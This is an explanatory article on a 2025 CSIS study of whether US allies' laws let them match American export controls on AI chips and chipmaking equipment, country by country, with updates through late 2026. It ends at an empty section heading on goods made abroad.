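# Can US allies legally match American AI chip export controls? The 2025 CSIS study

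## What the study asked and the American controls it used as a yardstick

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software, technology or services may go abroad. Most export controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 the United States extended them deep into a commercial industry by restricting China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI systems and to the machines that make those chips. Factories in allied countries make many of the machines and most of the chips. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, asked whether those countries' governments have the legal power to impose similar restrictions.

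Gregory C. Allen and Isaac Goldston published the study in March 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where Allen directed the Wadhwani AI Center and Goldston was a research associate. They found that US allies could partly match the American controls. Allied governments can generally add chips and chipmaking equipment to their own control lists without waiting for an international agreement, but they mostly lack the wider American powers over named buyers, particular uses, services, whole countries and goods made abroad. Yet the Netherlands and Japan had restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 under existing laws, so Allen and Goldston concluded that missing powers could not alone explain why allies had done less than Washington. Enforcement resources and political willingness also mattered.

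### Why the United States needs allies

American companies lead in chip design, but several stages of chip production depend on companies in other countries. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Carl Zeiss of Germany supplies optical components for them. Japan is a major source of other chipmaking equipment. South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips and has about half of the world's capacity for DRAM, the working memory of computers. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. If only American suppliers stop selling to China, Chinese customers may buy from these countries instead. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff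 from Japan or Korea".

Allen (2025) thinks this dependence matters most for equipment. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December, he called the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment the most important that the United States has established. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic (computing) chips, reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 and never received it. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might otherwise be at or near parity with the world leaders, but SMIC has spent years at the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers denote newer processes). The machine was Dutch, and Washington reportedly had to persuade the Dutch government to withhold such machines, which it did by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence.

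### Four kinds of control

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American controls on dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Allen and Goldston sorted its powers by what triggers a licence requirement.

A list-based control applies to items on a published list, which in the United States is the Commerce Control List. In October 2022 BIS added four entries for high-performance chips and for related chipmaking equipment and software. Such entries have to set thresholds, and suppliers design products to fall just below them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the American chip designer Nvidia responded to the new entries with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips with the link between processors slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS judged that such chips offered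 "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023, and Nvidia announced three more chips for China the following month.

An end-user control restricts exports based on who receives them. BIS maintains the Entity List, which names companies, institutions and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them with many goods that would not otherwise require one. The telecommunications company Huawei is the best-known entry. The weakness is that a listing covers only the party it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

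An end-use control, often called a catch-all, restricts an item because of what the buyer will do with it, even if the item is on no list. For decades the American version concerned weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended it to items used to produce advanced-node chips in China. It defined these chips as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells. BIS has changed the definition twice since, in December 2024 and January 2025.

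A services control restricts help, such as repair or technical advice, even when no controlled item is involved. The American version is the US Persons Rule, which covers citizens and companies. It too dealt with weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when BIS told all US persons they needed a licence to support advanced-node production in China. BIS did this without asking Congress for a new power, reasoning that such work "could involve 'support' for" weapons-related uses. Allen and Goldston call this reading novel, and none of the allies they surveyed had adopted it.

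Suppose a Chinese factory wants to make 7-nanometre chips. If it orders an advanced etching machine from an American supplier, the list-based control applies. If it orders an ordinary pump, the supplier still needs a licence if the factory's owner is on the Entity List or if the supplier knows what the factory produces. If it buys all its machines elsewhere, an American engineer still needs a licence to help install them. Together, these controls are much harder to get around than any one of them alone, but they still have gaps. The end-use control in particular depends on what the supplier knows, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this standard limits companies' liability.

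### Where a control comes from and how far it reaches

These controls can also differ in origin, target and territorial reach, and Allen and Goldston based their comparison on all three.

An export control is multilateral when a government applies a rule agreed in one of four international regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use items), the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons). It is unilateral when one government acts alone, and plurilateral when a few governments adopt it together outside the regimes. The American chip controls began as unilateral measures and became partly plurilateral in 2023, when the United States reportedly struck a deal with Japan and the Netherlands.

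A control is country-specific if it covers every buyer in a named country. The United States moved to this kind of control for AI chips after narrower restrictions failed to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. In 2015 the Commerce Department blocked Intel from selling processors to four organisations working on Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer used in research related to nuclear weapons, and from then on it generally refused sales to customers working with the Chinese military. Commercial customers could still buy the same chips, and shell companies passed them on. Allen and Goldston cite a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that American firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military was buying. In October 2022 the department stopped trying to separate military from commercial customers and controlled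 sales of high-end AI chips to any customer in China. BIS generally reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement worked much like a ban.

A control is extraterritorial if it governs goods made outside the country imposing it that never pass through that country. The United States imposes such controls through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), and no ally in the study has a meaningful equivalent.

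### The Foreign Direct Product Rule, step by step

The rule has two tests, one for how a product was made and one for where it is going. A foreign-made product meets the production test if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a direct product. The destination test differs between versions of the rule and may concern a listed company, a country or a use. If a product meets both tests, its maker needs an American licence to ship it, whatever the law of the maker's own country.

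Huawei's chips show how the mechanism works. Huawei designed them in China and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so the sales took place entirely outside the United States. But TSMC's factories used American equipment. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, and TSMC officially stopped supplying the company. This was a serious loss for Huawei, which, as Allen told the Senate, had launched a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one on sale. Allen describes the cut-off as temporary, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei later had its chips made at TSMC through other design firms.

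BIS has widened the rule repeatedly. In October 2022 it acted to stop Chinese firms from obtaining American chipmaking equipment and spare parts through foreign partners. The December 2024 extension went furthest. It added two foreign direct product rules for certain equipment made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Equipment now met the production test if it contained "any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits", and any chip made with American machines counted as U.S.-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that "effectively all chips on earth" qualify.

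A Korean company that builds a machine in Korea may need permission from Washington to sell it to China if the machine is of a type the rule specifies and contains a control chip from a factory that uses American tools. The rule covers only certain equipment and destinations, and it exempts countries whose own controls match the American ones. South Korea had no such exemption when the rule came out, because American officials had found that it lacked equivalent controls. An allied government must therefore either write its own restrictions or have its exporters subject to American ones, so the rule puts pressure on allies as well as restricting sales to China. How well it works without their cooperation is less certain. Allen and Goldston say only that the earlier expansions closed the loophole "at least in theory".

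### Why the international regimes cannot do this work

Most allied export control systems grew out of the four multilateral regimes, whose main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for chips. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War, but its members, which include Russia, don't share a common adversary as COCOM's did. Every participating country must agree to add an item to the Wassenaar list, and items can typically be added only once a year. The European Commission has complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

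Even when the members agree, adding a new entry can take up to three years, while Nvidia took about a month to announce replacements for its restricted chips.

Wassenaar's founding document also rules out a common control aimed at China, because it states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". This seems to limit only what members can do through the arrangement, since the United States is a member and imposed its China-wide controls under its own law. Allen and Goldston, however, treat it as a flat prohibition on targeting a single country. Like-minded governments have also tried to coordinate controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Both unilateral controls and informal coordination depend on the powers each country has under its national law, which Allen and Goldston set out to map.

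### How the study compared the countries

The study centers on four tables, one for each kind of control. Allen and Goldston compiled them from official statements and documents to compare the United States, the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. The tables for list-based and end-user controls separate powers by origin, target and territorial reach. Those for end-use and services controls leave out territorial reach, so they don't show whether a government could apply such a control abroad. Dutch and German law largely carries out a common EU regulation, so the study has fewer independent cases than rows.

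The country surveys that follow add history, press reports and conversations with allied officials, some of whom worked on export control in Germany or Japan. The study does not name these officials, so readers cannot check their remarks or judge how senior they were. Other unnamed officials commented on drafts, as did Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export controls. The study quotes at length from his Senate testimony about the weaknesses of the Dutch and Japanese measures.

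The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, funded the study, which includes the usual statement that its views are those of its authors. Nothing in the text suggests that RAND shaped the findings, but Allen and Goldston want the American strategy to succeed and treat an ally's departure from it as a gap to close.

Reading the statutes is the right way to establish whether a power exists in written law, but it is a weaker guide to practice. A government may refuse licences without announcing it, and Allen and Goldston allow for this when they write that no ally has put end-user controls on Chinese chip and AI firms, "at least not publicly". Reading a statute also cannot establish in advance whether a court would accept a new use of an old power. The tables do not measure how much any missing power has helped China.

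The American controls have changed since the study was published. Two of the rules in the study dated from January 2025, weeks before publication. One, the AI Diffusion Framework, would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numerical values) of the most capable closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit agency, found that the framework remained legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded it.

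The other January rule, which requires contract chipmakers to check their customers more closely, remains in force in a stricter form. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. The November rule also created an end-use control on chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. American policy on direct sales has loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review.

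## The power the allies share: adding items to a national control list

Allen and Goldston found that Dutch, German, Japanese and Taiwanese law all allow the government to add chips and chipmaking equipment to its national control list even if no multilateral regime covers them. South Korean law may allow this too. By March 2025, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had all used this power to control chipmaking equipment.

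The licensing office decides each application to export a listed item, so listing alone does not ban exports. Dutch officials, for example, consider the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. To block sales to a customer, a government has to list the item and then refuse the licence.

### Article 9 and the EU's member states

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) governs exports of dual-use items from all 27 member states. Until 2025, its common control list, Annex I, contained only items from the multilateral regimes and related treaties. Every member state must require a licence to export a listed item, but national authorities decide the applications, and a government could approve every one. Allen and Goldston concluded that the EU could not compel its members to follow the American restrictions on AI chips. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had said that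 it lacked "the necessary legal provisions" for uniform controls.

Member states can go beyond the common list. Article 9 of the regulation lets a government ban the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. Governments have read "public security" broadly. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 19 of the 27 member states as reporting additional controls under Article 9 as of May 2026. Some reported only that their law allows such controls. Others had lists, which vary widely. Italy controls exports of certain aircraft engines to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Latvia controls powerful air guns. France controls quantum computers and equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components.

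A listing in one member state does not automatically apply in the others. If the Netherlands lists a machine and a company exports the same model from Belgium, Article 10 allows Belgium to require a licence based on the Dutch listing. The Commission publishes the national lists so that governments can do this. Allen and Goldston found that poor consultation and inconsistent national laws made such coordination difficult in practice.

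The most recent compilation, published in July 2026, contains entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Spanish and Dutch lists include chipmaking equipment. Finland's covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, which train and run AI models, so at least one EU country has used its national list to control AI chips.

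### The Dutch equipment rules

Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 implements Article 9 in national law. It allows the minister responsible for foreign trade to impose a licence requirement by regulation, which is much quicker than passing a new act of parliament. The Netherlands used this power in June 2023 to control advanced chipmaking equipment, with effect from 1 September. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, also allows the government to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy.

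The Dutch government extended its controls three times before the study appeared. In September 2024 it added less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of a longer wavelength than EUV machines use. In October it announced controls on items related to quantum technology, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). In January 2025 it added measuring and testing equipment and software that optimises chip production, effective 1 April. All three were national measures based on Article 9, and none named China.

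### The German national list

Article 4 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act of 2013 allows the government to restrict exports to protect essential security interests, prevent disturbances to foreign relations, or preserve public order and security. The items appear in a national section of the German export control list, where Allen and Goldston counted 20 dual-use items that no multilateral regime covered.

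In July 2024 Germany added items related to chip manufacturing, including equipment for dry etching (removing material with gases or plasma) and for inspecting wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers build chips. German officials told CSIS that they did this to align with the American controls. These entries are worded very precisely. For example, a machine designed to etch in one direction needs a licence if it has a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controllable heating or cooling elements. A machine with 19 elements falls outside this entry, so suppliers could design around the German controls, as they did with the American chip thresholds.

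German officials also told CSIS that EU members and other allies are in effect exempt from the national controls. The list itself provides this exemption for the chip entries, which apply only to destinations outside the EU and a group of partner countries named in the EU regulation.

Other German entries apply only to particular countries. For example, Germany requires licences for certain fermenters going to Iran or North Korea and for certain heavy trucks going to Iran. These entries seem to conflict with another remark by the German officials, who said that country-specific restrictions have to go through a sanctions regime. The list suggests that a national entry can specify a destination, although no German entry specifies China.

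The German government can also restrict an individual transaction involving an unlisted item. Section 6 of the same act allows it to do so by administrative order to avert a danger to, among other things, Germany's essential security interests or foreign relations. Germany reported this power to the EU as one of its Article 9 measures, but Allen and Goldston do not discuss it.

### A common EU list that goes beyond the regimes

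The EU's position has changed most since the study. In November 2025 it added items to Annex I that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. This was the first time it had done so, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The new entries have "500"-series numbers, which distinguish them from those agreed on in the regimes.

The Commission did this under Article 17 of the regulation, an existing power that lets it amend Annex I by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, representing the member governments, objects within a set period. The Commission had previously used Article 17 to copy the regimes' decisions into EU law. On 23 May 2025, however, the member states told it that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission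 treated these commitments as a basis for amending the list. It adopted the change on 8 September, and the new list took effect on 15 November. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since the invasion of Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement in the regimes.

Most of the new entries on the EU list were already familiar to exporters in countries with national lists. The Dutch government repealed its additional controls on emerging technologies because the EU list now covered every item in them, and it also moved several kinds of chipmaking equipment from its national controls to the EU list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) explains that the Netherlands already controlled all but two of the newly listed items, and that the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either of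 those two. The Finnish foreign ministry said that Finland had controlled some of the items since September 2024. The new entries mainly extended a few countries' existing controls to all 27 member states.

The Netherlands kept national controls on equipment that the EU list did not yet cover. These still apply to DUV lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller and that align each new pattern with the one beneath it to an accuracy of between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Exporters also need a licence for equipment designed to raise such a machine's output by 1 percent or more, so customers cannot freely buy upgrades for machines they already own. Other Dutch controls cover machines that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium, systems that find very small defects on wafers, and software for designing DUV masks (the templates for circuit patterns).

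Some of this has since reached the EU list. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, a further update took effect on 20 November 2026. It added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and for cleaning single wafers, and it expanded the entries for integrated circuits. In July, the European Commission had argued in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) for a five-year extension of its power to amend the list. That power was originally granted for five years from September 2021.

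Allen and Goldston's finding that the EU cannot adopt uniform chip controls therefore needs revising. The EU now has a common list that includes items outside the regimes and is binding in every member state. But the Commission acted only after all 27 governments had agreed, and it is unclear whether it could have acted if one had refused. National authorities still handle licences and enforcement. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that the EU has no equivalent of the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce its controls.

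### Japan's cabinet orders

Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, first passed in 1949. Article 25 covers exports of technology and Article 48 covers exports of goods. Many of the items on the Japanese list come from the multilateral regimes, but Article 48 also allows the government to act alone if it believes an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". A Japanese control therefore needs a security justification, and protecting Japanese companies from Chinese competition would not be enough.

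The Japanese government cited this authority in March 2023, when it announced licence requirements for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment outside the regimes. In September 2024 it added scanning electron microscopes, which manufacturers use to inspect chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. On 17 January 2025 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed adding another 21 items, including chipmaking equipment that Japan had not previously controlled.

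Japan completed its next update soon after the study appeared. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a briefing on changes to the controls on important and emerging technologies, the government issued the cabinet order on 28 March 2025, and it took effect on 28 May. If this was the January proposal, as the timing and subject suggest, the process took a little over four months, whereas adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. METI said the purpose was to prevent the diversion of these technologies to military use, which fits the condition in Article 48. It also said that it was acting "under international coordination" and that some of the technical revisions reflected Wassenaar agreements, so the package was not purely unilateral.

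### South Korea and the wording of Article 19

South Korea is the hardest case because its law tied the national list to the regimes. Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act authorises the trade ministry to designate goods that need an export licence. Until August 2024 the ministry had to do this "in accordance with international export control regimes", so South Korea could not use Article 19 to control an item that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar.

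An amendment of 21 August 2024 added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Allen and Goldston think this may allow South Korea to list items that a smaller group of countries has agreed to control, such as those in the reported deal between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They are right to be cautious, because the new words still require cooperation with other countries and so do not obviously permit South Korea to list an item on its own, as Japan can. The study does not say how many countries must take part or how formal their agreement must be.

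When the study appeared, South Korea had not used the new wording to control advanced chip technology. It has since listed both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), by the Korean law firm BKL, describes national entries for both that were already in force when the ministry proposed replacing them in July 2026. If Allen and Goldston were right about March 2025, South Korea introduced these entries within the next sixteen months.

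The July proposal would make the controls much stricter. The existing entry covers an AI chip only if it passes thresholds for both computing power (a total processing performance, or TPP, of 6,000) and data transfer speed (600 gigabytes per second). A chip with a 400-gigabyte-per-second link, like the versions Nvidia made for China after October 2022, isn't covered, however fast it computes. The ministry proposed dropping the transfer speed threshold, which would close a gap that the United States had to close in its own rules in 2023.

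The ministry also proposed adding several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines that grow silicon or silicon-germanium layers, more types of lithography machine, eight categories of deposition equipment, and pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks from dust. It expected the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026.

BKL says the purpose is to align the Korean list with the regimes "and comparable multilateral cooperation", which closely follows the words added to Article 19. South Korea also proposed to replace its existing numbers with a 500 series, and several of the new numbers, including 3A501.a.16 for AI chips and 3B501.m for pellicles, also appear in the EU's list. This suggests that South Korea and the EU were working from a common set of controls developed outside the regimes' formal decisions. If so, South Korea has used the amended article in the way Allen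 and Goldston thought possible. This may also help South Korea win the exemption from the Foreign Direct Product Rule that it lacked in December 2024.

### Taiwan's borrowed lists

Taiwan does not belong to any of the four regimes, but it copies their items into its own lists. Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act, passed in 1993, is the legal basis for licensing what Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities. Of the five lists under this system, one is for exports to Russia and Belarus, one for North Korea and one for Iran. The other two, for dual-use items and for military goods, are based on EU lists. Taiwan has a separate rule for some chipmaking equipment going to China.

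Taiwan is outside the export control regimes, so their decisions don't limit what it may list. It models its list on the EU's dual-use list, which since November 2025 has included a 500 series of items that Wassenaar never agreed to control. If Taiwan copies that series, it will control those items without having to draft its own descriptions.

| Place | Legal basis | Use by March 2025 | Later changes, to December 2026 |
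|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2021/821: Article 17 for the common list, Article 9 for national lists | Common list limited to internationally agreed items | Items outside the regimes added in November 2025; further update in November 2026 |
| Netherlands | Article 9 and Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree | Equipment controls from 2023, extended in 2024 and 2025 | Many items moved to the EU list; national controls kept on other equipment |
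| Germany | Article 9 and Article 4 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | 20 items outside the regimes; chipmaking items added in July 2024 | National list still included chipmaking items in May 2026; new EU entries also apply |
| Japan | Articles 25 and 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 equipment types in 2023; 21 more items proposed in January 2025 | Further additions in force since 28 May 2025 |
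| South Korea | Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act, as amended in August 2024 | New wording unused for advanced chip technology | AI chips and equipment listed; stricter entries proposed for September 2026 |
| Taiwan | Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act | Five lists, two based on EU lists | EU dual-use list, its model, now goes beyond the regimes |

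## The powers the allies lack or use narrowly

Putting a machine on an export control list does not by itself stop companies from shipping unlisted parts for it or sending engineers to repair it. Kevin Wolf, the former US official whose Senate testimony Allen and Goldston quote, pointed this out in February 2023, soon after the reported deal between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The deal did not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced chip production in China, and it created no equivalent of the Entity List. It also did not restrict exports of unlisted goods to Chinese factories that make chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling China products that their American competitors could not.

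In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) said that no other country had yet adopted any of these controls. He thought the American versions had been disruptive but were "quickly becoming ineffective" because only the United States imposed them. Wolf is a trade lawyer who advises many American companies, which would benefit if their competitors faced the same rules. Allen and Goldston found the same gaps in 2025, but they cite his testimony for some of them, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

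### Named buyers

Most allied export control laws grew out of the multilateral regimes, which have nothing like the Entity List. The EU and its member states can single out a company only through sanctions, which all member governments must approve. The Dutch have a partial substitute. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), which represents American chip companies, Dutch authorities had indicated they might treat a buyer's presence on the Entity List as a sign of possible military use. They could then require a licence even for items that are not on a control list.

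South Korea has a denial list, but it follows UN Security Council sanctions, and China can veto those.

METI, Japan's trade ministry, has published information on suspect foreign organisations since 2002, and it added 42 organisations to its End User List in February 2025. The list does not ban exports, but an exporter must apply for a licence to supply a listed organisation unless the goods clearly will not contribute to the weapons that concern METI. Allen and Goldston write in one place that the list also covered certain military uses, but the notice METI (2025) issued that January mentions only weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and missiles.

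Japanese officials told CSIS that they planned a separate list of military end users. METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) has since extended the existing list to conventional weapons, from 9 October 2025, and brought it to 835 organisations, an increase of 87. METI could now presumably list a Chinese chipmaker that it suspected of supplying weapons developers, but it could not list one just for making advanced chips.

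Taiwan has changed more. It already had an entity list when the study appeared, but Allen and Goldston knew of no ally that had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries to its list. They were among 601 new entries that brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Taiwanese officials had drawn mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

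Accounts differ on what the listing requires. Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwanese companies need approval to ship anything to a listed firm. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), summarising the official statement, refers only to "controlled items". The Semiconductor Industry Association had earlier described a rule between the two, under which exporters generally also need a permit for unlisted goods if Taiwan's trade officials decide the goods could have a dual use. If that still applies, a supplier might need a permit to send SMIC a vacuum pump but not office chairs.

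Like the Entity List, Taiwan's list covers only the companies on it. In October 2024 *The Wire China* reported that TSMC had made chips for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. Listing Huawei would not by itself have stopped sales to Sophgo. Taiwan's list also omits some companies that the United States restricts. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Taiwan-based researcher urged the government to review the American listings from before 2022, though not to copy all of them.

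### Uses that require a licence

Allied catch-all controls also follow the multilateral regimes. The Missile Technology Control Regime requires its members to control unlisted items that may be intended for WMD delivery systems. Wassenaar has a similar provision for unlisted dual-use items with a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Neither provision covers exports to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips for phones and commercial data centres.

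The EU has both kinds of catch-all. It declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, although the Semiconductor Industry Association notes it is unclear whether this covers all military items or only lethal weapons. A member state may therefore be able to require a licence for an unlisted part if the exporter knows, or the authorities say, that the Chinese military will use it, but it cannot require one merely because the part will help a factory make 7-nanometre chips.

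In 2021 the EU added a third catch-all, for items specially designed for covert surveillance. It applies when they could contribute to internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Allen and Goldston call this power "untested", and its wording is too narrow to cover general-purpose AI chips. But the EU adopted it outside the multilateral regimes, so it could presumably adopt one for chipmaking the same way.

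Japan revised its catch-all control for conventional weapons in October 2025. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that it became clear after Russia invaded Ukraine that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had gone into conventional weapons. Exporters of certain unlisted goods, including integrated circuits and inspection equipment, must now apply for a licence if they confirm that the goods are for such weapons or if the buyer's background raises concerns.

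METI can now also require a licence for an unlisted item going to one of 27 trusted countries, including the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. This lets it act when it suspects the buyer will send the item to another country. The new rules still concern weapons, so they do not cover a purely commercial chip factory.

The Japanese government may restrict more exports than its rules require. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that METI officials sometimes informally advise companies not to export uncontrolled items. Because this advice is private, it is hard to know how often officials give it or whether companies comply.

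The study describes South Korea's and Taiwan's catch-all controls as limited to weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston make no separate recommendation about catch-all controls or end-user lists, though Wolf's critique covered both.

### Repairs, advice and the link to weapons

Allen and Goldston write that the allies control services only when they relate to WMD. Their section on the EU describes slightly broader rules, which also cover help with military uses in a country under an arms embargo and with parts for illegally exported military goods. Their table of services controls lists a WMD-related control for Taiwan, but their Taiwan section lists "N/A". They do not explain the difference, but under either version Taiwan has no services control on advanced chip production.

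The United States can control help with advanced chip production in China only because BIS, the American export control agency, treats that help as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. Under this reasoning, an engineer keeps a machine running, the machine makes advanced chips, the chips go into a supercomputer, and weapons designers use the supercomputer to model a missile. Wolf defends controls at each of these steps, but most people he met at export control conferences abroad expected a controlled item to have a direct link to a weapon. Some asked what 128-layer memory chips had to do with nuclear weapons.

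The study's Recommendation 1 is that allies should use existing law to restrict their citizens' support for advanced-node production in China. Allen and Goldston say foreign technical advice helped SMIC make the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. They argue that EU countries already have the power to control WMD-related services, so their refusal to include chipmaking is "a political choice".

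This is plausible, especially since allied officials told CSIS that they had found new uses for old powers against Russia. But a Dutch or Japanese court might not accept this reading of its own law, even though BIS could read American law this way. A repair visit is many steps removed from a nuclear weapon, and many ordinary industries could be linked to weapons in a similar way. EU governments might have an easier case under the military-use provision, which would not require a link to WMD, but they would need some evidence that a particular factory served the Chinese military. Allen and Goldston do not develop this alternative.

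South Korea and Taiwan restrict some technical help through other laws. A South Korean law requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 national core technologies. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that South Korea has repeatedly used the law to stop transfers to China that had no direct connection to weapons, but that the law does not cover goods.

Taiwan screens travel to China by people who work on its core technologies, which include making chips at 14 nanometres and below. This does not stop them from helping Chinese companies from Taiwan. In August 2024 DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, found that engineers in Taiwan were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain, helping it design controlled AI chips. A services control could cover this work wherever the engineers were.

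### Rules for a whole country

The Dutch government describes its export controls as "country-neutral", and German officials told CSIS that theirs apply in principle to all countries. When Japan announced its equipment controls in March 2023, its trade minister said they were not aimed at any one country. These controls still cover China, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume that export license applications should be denied, unlike the United States, which generally did for the chips it controlled.

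Allen and Goldston recommend that allies create China-specific restrictions on AI chips and related technologies (Recommendation 2). They point to the shell companies that passed American chips to the Chinese military before October 2022, and see no reason to expect allied controls to resist such diversion any better. They acknowledge the objections that allied companies would lose revenue and that China might retaliate. ASML's sales to China grew faster than its sales to the rest of the world between 2016 and 2024.

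The risk of diversion is a good reason not to rely on separating military from civilian buyers, but it is less clear that allies need a rule that names China. Dutch officials could refuse every Chinese application under their country-neutral rules, with the same effect on diversion. Naming China would make the policy more predictable and harder to relax quietly, but also make retaliation more likely. The American example has also become less persuasive because BIS began considering some chip sales to China case by case in January 2026.

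European law may already allow what the study recommends. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought an EU government could justify a country-specific control on grounds of public security, although none had used those grounds for that purpose by January 2022. The entries for Iran and North Korea on Germany's national list also suggest that the obstacle is mainly policy rather than law.

Taiwan is a partial exception because it treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, ion implantation, polishing and cleaning. Other strategic goods, including AI chips, follow the ordinary rules. Article 5 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act allows the government to restrict trade with a particular country or territory for national security, provided it submits the measure to the legislature within a month. Taiwan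 therefore seems to have the power to adopt Recommendation 2.

In June 2026 Taiwanese authorities were considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). At the time, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, which limited what the government could do about smuggled servers. The government's response includes five-year prison terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

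### Goods made abroad

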